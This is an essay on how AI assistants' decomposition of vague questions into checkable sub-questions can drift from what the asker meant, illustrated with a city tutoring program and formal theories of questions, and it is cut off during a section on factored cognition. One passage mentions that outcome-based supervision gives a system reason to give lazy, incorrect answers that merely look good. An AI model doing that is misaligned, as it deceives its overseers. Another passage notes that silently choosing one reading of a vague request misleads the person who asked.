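# When an AI turns a vague question into checkable sub-questions, does the meaning drift?

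## From a vague question to checkable ones

Decomposition means splitting a question, claim or task into parts, handling the parts separately and recombining the results. AI assistants now routinely do this with open-ended questions. They write several narrower sub-questions, look for an answer to each, and assemble what they find into a report. The principal, the person or body on whose behalf the assistant asks, then acts on that report. Every sentence in the report may be true even though the report doesn't answer the question the principal meant. Meaning drift is the difference between what the principal wanted to know and what they learn from the recombined answers.

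Suppose a city's education chief must decide whether to renew funding for a tutoring program and asks an AI assistant, "Is the new tutoring program working?" The assistant turns this into three questions it can check: whether attendance at sessions rose, whether enrolled pupils' test scores rose, and whether parents are satisfied. Even if all three answers are yes, the chief may not know whether to renew, because scores may have risen just as much among pupils without a tutor, and the same money might buy more learning elsewhere.

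### Why systems decompose

One reason to split a vague question is that the system needs something it can search for. No database records whether a program is working, but attendance logs and test results exist. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research assistants, describes a first stage of "query planning", in which the system turns a complex question into a structured sequence of sub-queries it can execute. Some systems run the sub-queries in parallel, others run them in order because later ones depend on earlier results, and others explore and prune a branching tree of possible plans. A prompt printed in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) includes instructions to keep splitting until each sub-question is simple enough, and the harder instruction to cover all potential user concerns.

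An agent can also use the list of sub-questions to decide when to stop. In *MuninAI* (2026), a research agent for independent research groups, each sub-question is marked open, resolved or unresolvable, and work normally ends when none remains open. The agent can then report what it failed to resolve instead of leaving it out. It may add sub-questions as it reads, but if a comparison with untutored pupils never gets onto the list, the agent can finish without one.

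Another reason to split a question is to check answers to it. *FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for web-search questions that have a single short answer. The system lists the requirements that a correct answer must meet, gathers evidence on each requirement for several candidate answers, and labels each one supported, not found or contradicted. A candidate's score is the share of its requirements labelled "supported". Averaged over four benchmarks, GPT-5-mini was right 59.2% of the time with one attempt. With four attempts, it was right 64.7% of the time when a single overall confidence score was used to choose among them, and 67.4% when each requirement was scored separately. For Gemini-3-flash, the three figures were 71.3%, 75.2% and 76.9%. Much of the gain therefore comes from having more attempts to choose from, and scoring each requirement separately adds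 two or three points.

Splitting a question also makes the verdict easier to inspect, because reviewers can see which requirement failed, which a single overall score would not show. One benchmark question in the same study was based on the assumption that the author of an article had won a certain architecture medal. The check for the medal returned "not found", and human reviewers confirmed that the author and the medalist were different people with the same name.

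The same reasoning applies to grading and training. Developers write a rubric (a list of separately checkable criteria, often weighted), a judge model scores each answer against it, and the scores can then guide further training. Without this kind of division, a developer has only an overall impression of a long report, and the chief has only a yes or no, with nothing specific to dispute.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

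The chief's question is imprecise in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes three phenomena that people treat as one in everyday speech.

- **Ambiguity** is the possession of several distinct meanings. "Bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. "Working" can mean running as planned or doing pupils good.
- **Vagueness** is the lack of a sharp boundary. "Bald" has one meaning, but some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Likewise, no particular gain in test scores marks the point at which tutoring begins to work.
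- **Underspecification** is missing information. Someone with three sisters who announces a visit to "one of my sisters" speaks clearly and still leaves out which one. The chief has not said which grades matter or what else the money could pay for.

Usage varies between fields. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use "ambiguity" for both of the first two, since many contested words have both properties. For example, "harmful" covers physical, emotional and reputational harm, each with unclear edges. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) uses a single property, "softness", the diversity of valid interpretations that a description permits. For AI requests, *LHAW* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones by their consequences. An ambiguous request has several valid readings, each of which leads to a potentially complete answer, whereas nobody can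 carry out an underspecified request without the missing information. Users may not know which details the system needs.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a speaker can settle an ambiguity by saying which sense they meant, but cannot settle a borderline case that way. For example, a speaker cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. The assistant can ask the chief which sense of "working" they meant and expect an answer. If it asks how many points of improvement count as working, the chief may not have a number in mind, and any cut-off they give is a decision made for this purpose.

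### Four steps at which the meaning can change

The assistant has to interpret the request, choose sub-questions, answer them and combine the answers. The meaning can drift at any of these steps, and a later step rarely corrects the drift.

*Interpreting the request.* The assistant might take "working" to mean "running as planned". It might then check attendance and report that the program is well run to a chief who wanted to know whether children were learning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the general pattern ambiguity collapse. A model settles on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the people who would ordinarily debate which to use. In their example, a manager asks a model for the most "qualified" job candidate. The word might refer to productivity, leadership or team cohesion, but the model may rank the applicants by whatever proxies are salient to it and present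 its top choice as fact. The paper is conceptual, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a model must often pick one interpretation to be useful at all.

A model could ask the user what a vague question means. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognize an ambiguous question when told to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when just given the question to answer. If a model guesses instead, its result rests on hidden assumptions about what the user meant. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) found that better clarifying questions correlated with better final reports, but systems that are better overall might simply do both well.

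*Choosing sub-questions.* Operationalization is the replacement of a vague term or question with something that people can observe or check. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework from political science that breaks this move into stages. It begins with a background concept, the whole loose cluster of things people mean by a word. From that, researchers select a systematized concept, which is an explicit definition tied to observable phenomena. They then build instruments to measure it, and the instruments yield measurements. (Wallach and colleagues reserve the word "operationalization" for the building of instruments.)

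In the tutoring case, the background concept is everything people might mean by a working program. A systematized version could be "enrolled pupils read better than they would have without tutoring". The instrument might be a spring reading test given to enrolled pupils and a similar group without tutors, and the measurement the difference in points. The assistant skipped the definition and asked, "did enrolled pupils' test scores rise?" Children usually read better in May than in September, so the answer could be yes even if the program does nothing. Wallach and colleagues warn that when nobody writes the definition down, most people can no longer see or contest the choices built into the instruments. In their main example, researchers count certain linguistic patterns to measure text that demeans social groups, and a colleague exposes a gap by pointing out that the patterns leave out common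 slurs.

Some systems check their own sub-questions. *Hi-Q* (2026), which handles questions that need several linked facts, has a model verify that two proposed parts are together equivalent to the original question, and repair them if they are not. Zhao and colleagues reviewed decompositions by hand and judged 30 of 30 from GPT-5-mini and 29 of 30 from Gemini-3-flash to be faithful. Those questions already spelled out their conditions. A question like "Is it working?" doesn't, so there is much less for such a check to compare.

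A sub-question can lose its context when it is passed to the system that answers it. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives an example from fact-checking, where systems split a long text into claims and verify each one independently. A system extracts the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" from a sentence about Smith supporting them during a podcast on electric vehicles. A checker might then find Smith opposing health care regulation and mark the claim false, although this doesn't contradict the original sentence. Similarly, a search given only the question "did test scores rise?" might return the citywide average, which a few hundred tutored pupils barely affect.

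Metropolitansky and Larson propose writing a second version of the claim with all of its context restored, then gathering evidence separately for each version. If the verdicts differ, the missing context mattered. Their system, Claimify, does not extract claims from a sentence when the context doesn't make clear which reading is right.

Meaning can drift when the answers to the sub-questions are recombined. Suppose attendance rose and parents are happy, but scores stayed flat. An assistant that counts passed checks might report that the program is largely working, because two of the three passed. For a chief who funds tutoring to raise scores, the flat scores mean it isn't working. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their system weights all sub-questions equally, though some may matter more. They also found that wrong answers pass many checks. In a small sample of five incorrect candidates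 per model, the system labeled 43.3% of the requirements supported for GPT-5-mini's candidates and 80.7% for Gemini-3-flash's. This does limited harm on a search puzzle, since a correct answer must meet every requirement and should outscore the rest. A policy question has no such rule, so someone has to decide how to weigh the parts against each other.

### Clarification, drift and plain error

Making a question precise always changes it somewhat, so a change isn't enough to show drift. The encyclopedia's entry on vagueness gives the example of whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. Stipulating that "decapitate" means "remove a head" makes the answer yes, but it replaces the original question with one that only sounds the same. Stipulations can also be reasonable, and the entry suggests judging them by their simplicity, their fruitfulness and how much of ordinary usage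 they conserve. When the question is meant to inform a decision, the obvious further test is whether the principal would accept the sharper version as a fair statement of what they wanted to know.

The result of a study can depend on which precise question it answers, as Hand (1994) shows in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*. In a trial of two drugs for stomach ulcers, 11 patients in each group withdrew because of side effects. Among those who stayed, 11 of 18 recovered on the first drug and 13 of 15 on the second. If the withdrawals are counted as failures, the figures become 11 of 29 and 13 of 26, and the second drug's lead shrinks from about 26 percentage points to 12. Both analyses are valid, but the first concerns what the drugs do for people who take them, and the second concerns what happens when doctors prescribe them. The same choice arises with children who drop out of tutoring.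 A reading specialist who wants to know whether the sessions teach anything might fairly leave them out. But the chief pays for a program that some children will quit, so leaving them out would be a drift from the chief's question.

Drift can even reverse an answer. Hand takes "is treatment A better than treatment B?" to mean that a future subject would more likely than not score higher under A, or P(Z_A − Z_B > 0) > ½, where both scores belong to the same person. Often each person can receive only one treatment, so researchers compare two separate groups. A common method, the Wilcoxon test, then tests whether P(X_A − Y_B > 0) > ½, where the scores belong to different people. One of these probabilities can be above ½ while the other is below it.

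Three invented pupils are enough to show it. Without tutoring they would score 10, 20 and 30, and with tutoring 15, 25 and 0, so tutoring helps two of the three. Now pair each tutored score with each untutored score. The tutored score wins only three of the nine pairings: 15 beats 10, and 25 beats 10 and 20. An analyst could carry out the second comparison perfectly and tell the chief that tutoring does worse, though most pupils gain from it. (The chief may well care more about the third pupil's collapse than about either probability, and neither analysis would raise that.)

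Hand calls this an error "of the third kind", the right answer to the wrong question. A plain error is a wrong answer to a sub-question that may have been a good one, as when the assistant reads the wrong column of a spreadsheet and reports a rise where scores fell. The statistics magazine Significance reports a similar distinction between the "big approximation", which maps the real question onto a technical one, and the "small approximation", which solves the technical one. Rechecking the spreadsheet can fix a plain error but not drift, because the spreadsheet may already be correct. The citywide average in the tutoring case is also drift, even though it arises while the assistant is answering, because the figure is accurate but answers a different question.

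### Proxy questions and measurable parts

Two forms of drift recur in research on people and on machines. In one, the answerer replaces the intended question with a proxy question that is easier to answer or measure. For example, an answerer might ask whether parents are satisfied instead of whether their children learned more, because a short survey can answer the first question, while the second takes a comparison group and most of a year. Hand (2023) accuses many statisticians of similarly pursuing mathematically tractable alternatives to the question that researchers need to ask. In a 1962 paper that Hand revisits, John Tukey preferred an approximate answer to the right question, however vague, to an exact answer to the wrong question, which "can always be made precise".

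In the other case, the answerer attends only to the measurable parts of the question. Each sub-question may be a fair piece of the original, but none addresses what is hard to count. For example, the chief may care whether struggling readers have begun to pick up books unprompted, or whether tutoring pulls children out of lessons they need. Leaving these out reduces coverage, the share of what matters to the principal that at least one sub-question addresses.

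The two failures can occur together, but finding them takes different methods. One can detect a proxy by asking whether its answer could be yes while the answer to the intended question is no. A gap in coverage leaves no sub-question to test this way, so finding it requires an independent account of what the principal cares about. Even then, the missing item may have no good measure. If an agent can mark a sub-question unresolvable, as MuninAI's can, it can still report the concern, provided it wrote the concern down.

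## When do sub-questions answer the original question?

Philosophers and linguists have given exact accounts of when one question helps answer another. An assistant can use these accounts to test a list of sub-questions before it collects any data. The tests work best on questions that already have a precise meaning, so the tutoring example first needs a precise version of "working". The vagueness can be added back later.

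### Questions as divisions of the possibilities

The philosopher Charles Hamblin argued in 1958 that understanding a question means knowing what would count as an appropriate answer to it. Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof developed this idea into partition semantics in the 1980s. As the linguist van Rooij (2009) explains in *Comparing questions and answers*, the theory starts with all possible situations, or ways things might be. A question divides these situations into cells. Two situations belong to the same cell if the question has the same true and complete answer in both. The cells never overlap, and together they contain every situation.

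"Is John sick?" has two cells. "Who of John and Mary are sick?" has four: both, only John, only Mary, and neither. A complete answer picks out one cell, and a partial answer rules out at least one. "John is sick" is a partial answer to the second question because it rules out two of the four cells.

A question Q entails a question R if every cell of Q lies inside some cell of R:

Q ⊑ R if and only if, for every q in Q, there is an r in R such that q ⊆ r.

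If question Q entails question R, anyone who knows the complete answer to Q also knows the answer to R, whatever the situation. To test a decomposition, we can combine the sub-questions into one joint question, whose complete answers are the possible combinations of answers to the sub-questions. The sub-questions settle the original question if the joint question entails it.

Suppose the chief counts the program as working if enrolled pupils gained more than similar pupils who didn't enroll. Call this claim G. Let A be the claim that attendance rose and S the claim that enrolled pupils' scores rose. Each claim can be true or false, so there are eight possible situations.

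| | G: gained more | Not G: did not gain more |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance rose, scores rose | 1 | 2 |
| Attendance rose, scores did not | 3 | 4 |
| Attendance did not rise, scores did | 5 | 6 |
| Neither rose | 7 | 8 |

The rows are the cells of the joint question about attendance and scores, and the columns are the cells of the chief's question. Every row includes one situation from each column, so the assistant can't tell which column the city is in from A and S alone. If both rose, the city may be in situation 1 or in situation 2, where similar pupils improved just as much without tutoring. Falling scores don't answer the chief's question either, because in situation 3 tutored pupils might have lost ground in a disrupted school year while similar pupils lost more.

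If the assistant asks about A and G instead, the joint question has the cells {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {5, 7} and {6, 8}. Each lies inside a single column, so these sub-questions do settle the chief's question. But G alone settles it, so A is unnecessary. Attendance may still help explain why a program failed, but including A becomes a problem if the assistant simply counts favorable answers.

Whether a sub-question is good enough also depends on what the principal already knows. Van Rooij gives the example of someone who asks which languages are official in Belgium and is told "the official languages of its major neighboring countries". This answers the question for someone who knows the neighbors and their languages. Suppose the chief already knows that scores stayed flat among similar pupils without tutors. Situations 2, 3, 6 and 7 are then impossible, and S and G have the same answer in each remaining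 situation, so "Did scores rise?" is now an adequate question. If the assistant only assumes that those scores stayed flat, the question looks adequate when it isn't.

### Sub-questions as a strategy

People often approach a large question through a series of smaller ones, which the linguist Roberts (2012) calls a strategy of inquiry in *Information structure in discourse*. Roberts defines a "subquestion" as one that the larger question entails, meaning that a complete answer to the larger question would also answer it. For example, "Who ate what?" entails "What did Hilary eat?", which entails "Did Hilary eat bagels?" In Roberts's example, the only people are Hilary and Robin and the only foods are bagels and tofu, so answering four yes-or-no questions, one for each pairing of person and food, fully answers "Who ate what?"

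The strategy works because the people and foods are known in advance. Nobody has made a similar list of the things that matter about a tutoring program. By Roberts's definition, the attendance question isn't even a subquestion of the chief's question, since someone could know G without knowing whether attendance rose.

Roberts also allows sub-questions that the larger question does not entail, as long as a complete answer to the sub-question, together with shared background knowledge, at least partly answers the larger one. A difficult case is "What kinds of seafood will John eat?" followed by "Isn't John allergic to clams?" If he is, he won't eat them, but if he isn't, he may still avoid them for another reason, such as keeping kosher. Roberts treats the allergy question as part of an unspoken bridging question, "What reasons would John have for not eating clams?", and assumes that people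 eat whatever they have no reason to avoid.

Many checks on a program are similarly one-sided. If no pupils attended, tutoring can't have helped them, but good attendance doesn't show that they learned anything. The bridging question is "What could have stopped the program from working?", and poor attendance is only one possibility. If a report states this question, readers can see that good attendance rules out just one cause of failure. Otherwise, they may take it as evidence of success.

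The logician Wiśniewski (2001), in *Questions and Inferences*, uses a stricter relation called erotetic implication, from the Greek word for "question". Let X be a set of background statements. A question Q implies a question Q₁ on the basis of X when two conditions hold:

1. If Q has a true direct answer and everything in X is true, then Q₁ has a true direct answer as well. (A direct answer gives just enough information to answer the question.)
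2. Every direct answer to Q₁, together with X, narrows the possible answers to Q to a smaller set that is not empty.

Suppose Andrew left for Paris, London or Moscow, and we know that morning departures go to Paris or London and evening departures go to Moscow. "Did Andrew leave in the morning or in the evening?" meets both conditions, because "morning" narrows the options to Paris and London, and "evening" narrows them to Moscow. If the original question is whether Andrew left for Chicago or New York, "Did Andrew leave for the US?" fails the second condition, because "yes" rules out neither city. The question whether any pupils attended fails for the same reason. Wiśniewski calls the required property "open-minded cognitive usefulness", since every possible answer to the sub-question must help.

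Requiring every answer to a sub-question to rule out some answer to the original is very demanding when the original is a yes-or-no question. Ruling out one of two answers leaves only the other, so every answer to the sub-question must settle the original. For example, "How much did enrolled pupils gain?" doesn't settle whether they gained more than similar pupils, who might have gained more or less than any given figure. "How much did similar pupils gain?" doesn't settle it either, but the two figures together do.

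The assistant can avoid this difficulty by treating the two figures as one joint question. The chief's question implies the joint question, which in turn implies each of its halves, because knowing one figure narrows the possible pairs. Wiśniewski notes that erotetic implication does not always carry through such a chain, and here the chief's question does not directly imply either half. The assistant therefore needs to test the list as a whole, since testing each sub-question against the original would lead it to discard both halves of a sound comparison.

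### The counterexample test

A list of sub-questions fails to settle the original question exactly when two possible situations agree on every sub-answer but differ on the original answer, so testing a list means looking for such a pair. If such a pair exists, both situations lie in the same cell of the joint question but in different cells of the original, so the joint question doesn't entail the original. Conversely, if a cell of the joint question doesn't fit inside any cell of the original, it must contain such a pair.

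Before reporting good news, an assistant can do a simpler version of this search by supposing that every sub-answer is favorable and looking for a situation in which the principal would still say no. For the attendance and score questions, situation 2 is a counterexample. The assistant could describe it to the chief: "Attendance and scores both rose, but similar pupils without tutors improved just as much. Would you call that working?" If the chief says no, the sub-questions are not enough to answer the original question.

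This is the check for a proxy question when the assistant applies it to one sub-question. Applying it to the whole list can also reveal missing questions, because the imagined situation may include facts that none of the sub-questions mention. For example, attendance, scores and parents' satisfaction might all have risen while tutoring took pupils out of science lessons. If the chief would then call the program a failure, the list is missing a question about lost lessons.

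The chief can take this test without defining "working." Judging a described case is often easier than stating a rule that covers all cases, and the verdict shows where a proposed rule goes wrong. But someone has to think of the case. An assistant can list all eight situations that three yes-or-no facts allow, while twenty facts allow more than a million. Failing to find a counterexample is therefore weak evidence that none exists, especially if the same model wrote the sub-questions and searched for the exceptions.

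A list can pass the test for favorable answers and still mislead when the answers are mixed. Suppose the assistant asks about A and G. If both answers are favorable, the program must be working, so there is no counterexample. But if attendance fell and G holds, the assistant might report a mixed result even though the chief's answer is yes. The assistant can find idle questions like A by removing each question in turn and checking whether the remaining answers still settle the original. It should also look for a situation such as 7, where every answer on the list is unfavorable but the principal would say yes. This second check is especially important for a chief who is inclined to cut the funding.

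Applied strictly, the counterexample test rejects almost every real measurement, because even a careful comparison of pupils can favor tutoring by chance. Someone making a decision needs to know how likely the misleading cases are and how much harm they would do.

### What a sub-answer is worth to a decision

Van Rooij points out that an answer can be relevant without ruling anything out. "Most probably not" is a useful reply to "Will John come?", although John might still come. To measure usefulness of this kind, van Rooij borrows a formula from statistical decision theory. The value of a question is the payoff that the decision maker can expect after hearing the answer, minus the payoff they can expect by deciding now:

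EUV(Q) = Σ P(q) × max EU(a given q) − max EU(a)

Here q is a possible answer, P(q) is its probability, and EU(a) is the expected payoff of an action a. The decision maker picks the best action in each case. The value is zero if no answer would change what they do.

Suppose renewal is worth +100 to the chief if the program works and −100 if it doesn't, while stopping is worth 0. The chief thinks the program has a 0.5 probability of working. Renewing and stopping both have an expected value of 0, so deciding now is worth 0.

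The assistant could ask whether enrolled pupils' scores rose. Scores usually rise over a school year, so suppose the answer is "yes" with probability 0.8 if the program works and 0.7 if it doesn't. Or it could ask whether a sample of enrolled pupils gained more than a sample of similar pupils who weren't enrolled. Samples can be unrepresentative, so suppose this answer is "yes" with probability 0.8 if the program works and 0.2 if it doesn't.

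| | Did scores rise? | Did the sample gain more than similar pupils? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Probability that the program works, after "yes" | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Expected payoff of renewing, after "yes" | 6.67 | 60 |
| Value of the question | 5 | 30 |

The probability of a "yes" to the score question is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75. After a "yes", the probability that the program works is 0.4/0.75, or about 0.53, and renewing has an expected payoff of 6.67. After a "no", renewing has a negative expected payoff, so the chief stops and gets 0. The question is therefore worth 0.75 × 6.67 = 5. The same steps for the comparison give 0.5 × 60 = 30. Learning for certain whether the program works would be worth 50.

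Both sub-questions have yes-or-no answers that a judge model could check against records, so a system that selects only for checkability wouldn't favor the comparison, even though it is worth six times as much to the chief. These values don't include the effort of finding the answers. If the comparison took 26 more units of effort than the score question, measured on the same scale, the score question would be the better choice. Forecasting researchers have tried a similar way of measuring how informative real questions are.

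The value also depends on the chief's starting beliefs. If the chief gave the program a 0.6 probability of working, they would renew it without further information, for an expected payoff of 20. Under the same assumptions, a "no" on the score question would lower the probability to exactly 0.5, which gives no reason to switch, so the score question would be worth nothing. The comparison would still be worth 20.

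A sub-question can matter even if it reveals nothing about whether the program works. In one of van Rooij's examples, John is deciding whether to go to a party in the hope of meeting Mary. Going has an expected value of 3.5 and staying home has 4. If John learns that Mary would welcome his advances, the value of going rises to 6 and he should go. He is no surer that Mary will be there, but he has more to gain if she is.

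For the chief, one such question is what else the money could buy. Suppose another program had a guaranteed payoff of 70. Renewal has an expected payoff of only 60 even after a favorable comparison, so the chief would fund the other program whatever the comparison showed, and the value of the comparison would fall from 30 to zero. An assistant that investigated only the tutoring program would miss the alternative that decides the matter.

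No list of sub-questions is best for every purpose. Van Rooij cites a theorem that question Q entails question R if and only if Q is at least as valuable as R for every possible decision problem. The theorem is a special case of a result that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. If neither question entails the other, Q is more valuable for some decision and R is more valuable for another. Attendance records are little help in deciding whether to renew tutoring, but someone deciding how many tutors to schedule next month may need them more than a comparison of scores.

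The decision may even determine what the question means. *Questioning to resolve decision problems* (van Rooy, 2003), an earlier paper by the same linguist under another spelling of his name, repeats an example about Jill, who has just arrived in Helsinki. If a flight attendant asks whether Jill knows where she is, "Helsinki" is a good answer. If a taxi driver asks the same question as Jill gets out of the cab, "Helsinki" shows that she doesn't really know. Van Rooy proposes that the words of a question leave its meaning partly open, and that listeners choose the interpretation most useful for the decision they think the speaker faces, or the less detailed one if two are equally useful.

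On this account, an assistant that knows the chief is deciding on renewal has good reason to read "Is it working?" as a question about effects. If it guesses the wrong decision, it will choose the wrong interpretation just as confidently. A finding can also be useful without answering the question. For example, learning that the council has already abolished the tutoring budget settles whether to renew the program but not whether it works. Van Rooy acknowledges this and suggests requiring an answer to be about the question as well as useful.

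### When the question is vague

The calculations above assume a sharp line between a program that works and one that doesn't. Partition semantics needs such a line because every situation must belong to exactly one cell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* describes how this requirement causes difficulty when people want to distinguish two situations but don't care about the difference between either of them and a third. For example, the chief may care whether the extra gain was three points or five, but not whether it was three or four, or four or five. A partition can't represent this because if three shares a cell with four, and four with five, then three must share a cell with five.

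Some newer theories drop this requirement. Ciardelli (2017), in *Question meaning = resolution conditions*, defends the view that a question's meaning is what it would take to resolve it. Answers that resolve a question may then overlap, as "three or four points" and "four or five points" do. This removes the formal difficulty, but someone must still specify which information resolves the question, and a chief with no cut-off in mind may be unable to.

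Supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness that the philosopher Kit Fine developed in a 1975 paper, starts from the premise that vague words have no cut-off. Under this theory, a sentence with a vague word is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making the word precise, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither. For a question put to an assistant, the admissible sharpenings are the readings that the principal would accept as fair ways to make the question exact. The assistant can answer the question under each sharpening and check whether the answers agree.

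Suppose the chief would accept three sharpenings, all of which compare enrolled pupils with similar pupils:

- Enrolled pupils gained more in reading, by any amount.
- They gained at least three points more in reading.
- They gained at least three points more on the average of reading and mathematics.

If the extra gains were six points in reading and two in mathematics, the average is four and the program works under every sharpening. The assistant can say yes without asking the chief to choose. If the extra gains were four points and one point, the average is 2.5, and the program works under the two reading sharpenings but fails under the one that includes mathematics. The assistant should then report that the answer depends on whether mathematics counts, because a plain "yes" would hide a choice that belongs to the chief.

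When several precise versions of a vague question get the same answer, the agreement tells us little unless the versions differ in ways that could change the answer. An assistant might ask whether enrolled pupils' scores have risen by at least one, two or three points since September, and find that the answer is yes each time. But the chief might reject all three versions because none includes a comparison with other pupils. A more useful set would vary choices such as the comparison group, the subject and the treatment of children who quit. One practical way to get such a set is to ask independent analysts, who often interpret the same question differently.

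The set of fair readings is itself vague. For example, the chief may be unsure whether a reading that ignores mathematics is fair. If the answer changes only under a doubtful reading like this, the assistant can say so without giving it the same weight as readings the chief would readily accept. Supervaluationism also counts "The program is working or it isn't" as true because it is true under every sharpening, even when the sharpenings disagree and neither half is true by itself. Many critics find this odd. An assistant that has to answer yes or no can therefore give a definite answer to a question that has none.

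### Sharpening and changing the subject

An assistant also needs a way to judge whether a more precise version of a question is a good one. Rudolf Carnap called replacing an inexact concept with an exact one "explication" and gave four criteria for it in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, and it should have exact rules of use. It should also be fruitful, which for a scientific concept means that it supports many general statements, and as simple as the other three criteria allow. One of Carnap's examples is the concept of fish. The everyday concept included whales, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower one that excludes them. The narrower concept departs from ordinary usage, but zoologists can make more general statements about the animals it covers.

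Carnap thought that a proposed explication can be more or less satisfactory but not exactly right or wrong, because the old concept is too inexact to settle the matter. He also wanted people to begin by clarifying informally, with examples, which use of the word they had in mind. The tutoring case shows why the order of the criteria matters. "Enrolled pupils' scores rose" is exact and very simple, but by that measure almost any program would count as successful in an ordinary year. "Enrolled pupils gained more than similar pupils" takes more work to measure, but it is just as exact and fits the chief's purpose much better. A system that rewards only exactness and simplicity will tend to choose the score question.

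In an essay for a 1963 volume on Carnap's philosophy, P. F. Strawson objected that explication, which replaces an everyday concept with an exact scientific one, can change the subject. Someone puzzled by the everyday concept wants to understand that concept, so the replacement doesn't help them. Strawson compared this to giving a physiology textbook to a person who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. The textbook may be what Hand called the right answer to the wrong question, correct in every detail but not about what the person wanted to understand.

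Carnap replied in the same volume that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but less effective than a specialized instrument for particular tasks. W. V. Quine defended explication on similar grounds in *Word and Object* (1960). He held that explicating an unclear expression means picking out the functions that make it worth keeping and finding a clearer substitute that performs them. The substitute doesn't have to mean the same as the original.

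These replies are persuasive when we know what the vague word is used for. The chief uses "working" to decide about funding, and a precise comparison may serve that purpose better than the vague word. The replies are less persuasive when the question has several purposes or the person asking is still trying to understand what matters. A chief who asks whether tutoring is working may partly be asking what the city owes its struggling readers, which a score can't answer.

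Strawson argued that exact concepts can shed light on the original problem, but only if someone shows how they connect with the ordinary concept and where they depart from it. An assistant can do this in one sentence: "I took 'working' to mean that enrolled pupils gained more in reading than similar pupils, which leaves out their confidence and any lessons they missed." The chief can then object to the substitution before relying on the answer.

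### A principal who has not made up their mind

All of these tests depend on input from the principal. Partition semantics needs a way to sort situations by answer, the counterexample test needs verdicts on cases, and the value calculation needs payoffs. Ordinary questions may not always supply this much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists disagree about whether every question has a definite set of direct answers. Wiśniewski notes that an ordinary question with several readings has several formal representations, and that for some questions, often "why" and "how" questions, it may make no sense to speak of a set of just-sufficient answers. *Erotetic implications* (1994) contains theorems on reducing questions to sequences of yes-or-no questions, but they apply to well-posed questions and offer no method for making the chief's question well posed.

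The missing content is often a comparison. The encyclopedia describes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's theory that people haven't asked a particular "why" question until they specify the contrast. Asking why northern birds fly south for the winter when mammals don't is different from asking why the birds fly south rather than west. "Is it working?" similarly leaves out the comparison. The chief might be comparing tutoring with no tutoring, with last year's program or with smaller classes for the same money, and the answer could be different each time.

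Sometimes the chief knows the intended comparison but hasn't stated it. The assistant can then treat the chief's meaning as an unknown and calculate the value of asking about it. Suppose the sessions ran as planned but enrolled pupils gained no more than similar pupils who weren't enrolled. Renewal is worth +100 to the chief if the chief cares about delivery and −100 if the chief cares about learning, and the assistant thinks the two are equally likely. If the assistant guesses, the expected payoff of renewing is 0. If it asks, the chief renews only when renewal is worth +100, so the expected payoff is 50. In this example, asking the chief one question is worth more than collecting any further data on the program.

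If the chief hasn't decided what matters, there is no answer yet for the assistant to discover. The chief may say "I'm not sure" about a described case, or give inconsistent verdicts on two similar cases. These replies are still useful because they show which decision remains to be made. The assistant can check whether all the aims the chief might settle on favor the same action. If they do, the chief can act without choosing among them. If they don't, the answer has to be conditional, such as "Renew if the aim is to help the weakest readers, and stop if it is to raise the citywide average."

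Meaning drift is harder to define in this case because the chief had no settled question for the report to depart from. An assistant that silently picks a reading still does something wrong, because it makes the chief's decision for them. The chief might accept that reading afterward, but acceptance is poor evidence once the chief knows the results, because a chief who hopes to renew may accept whichever reading produces a "yes". The chief's judgments about described cases are more trustworthy if made before seeing the data.

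## Arguments and trials of factored cognition

A list of sub-questions that would settle the chief's question can still fail if whoever answers them doesn't know what the chief meant. Factored cognition carries this risk by design. It divides a piece of thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks, gives each to a worker (a person or an AI model) who sees little of the whole problem, and combines their answers.

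Ought, a research organization, tested factored cognition with human participants. Its *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which someone has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a hard question. They can hand up to 100 tasks to equally capable and motivated copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that its answer arrives immediately. If each copy can call on 100 more, the two levels together contain 10,100 assistants, who put in more than 2,500 hours of work even though nobody thinks for longer than 15 minutes.

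The idea is central to iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Beth Barnes, who worked with Christiano at OpenAI, explained the steps on the podcast AXRP (2021). Developers first train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person can then pass parts of a larger problem to that model. Next, the developers train a second model to imitate the whole team, so that it does alone what took two levels of workers, and each repetition of the process adds another level.

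Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, wanted such a method because people may be unable to judge an expert system's final answers. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in late 2019, compares this to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which gives the physicist a reason to give lazy and incorrect answers. Ought contrasts this "outcome-based" supervision with "process-based" supervision, in which people supervise the individual steps of a decomposition they can understand. The chief can't redo a whole evaluation of tutoring, but someone on the staff could check that a table contains the figure one worker took from it.

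### What a sub-question has to carry

Checking one step at a time is enough only if each sub-question contains everything needed to answer it. Suppose the chief set up the tutoring for struggling readers and tells the assistant this. The assistant notes at the top of its plan that "target pupils" means enrolled pupils who began the year behind in reading.

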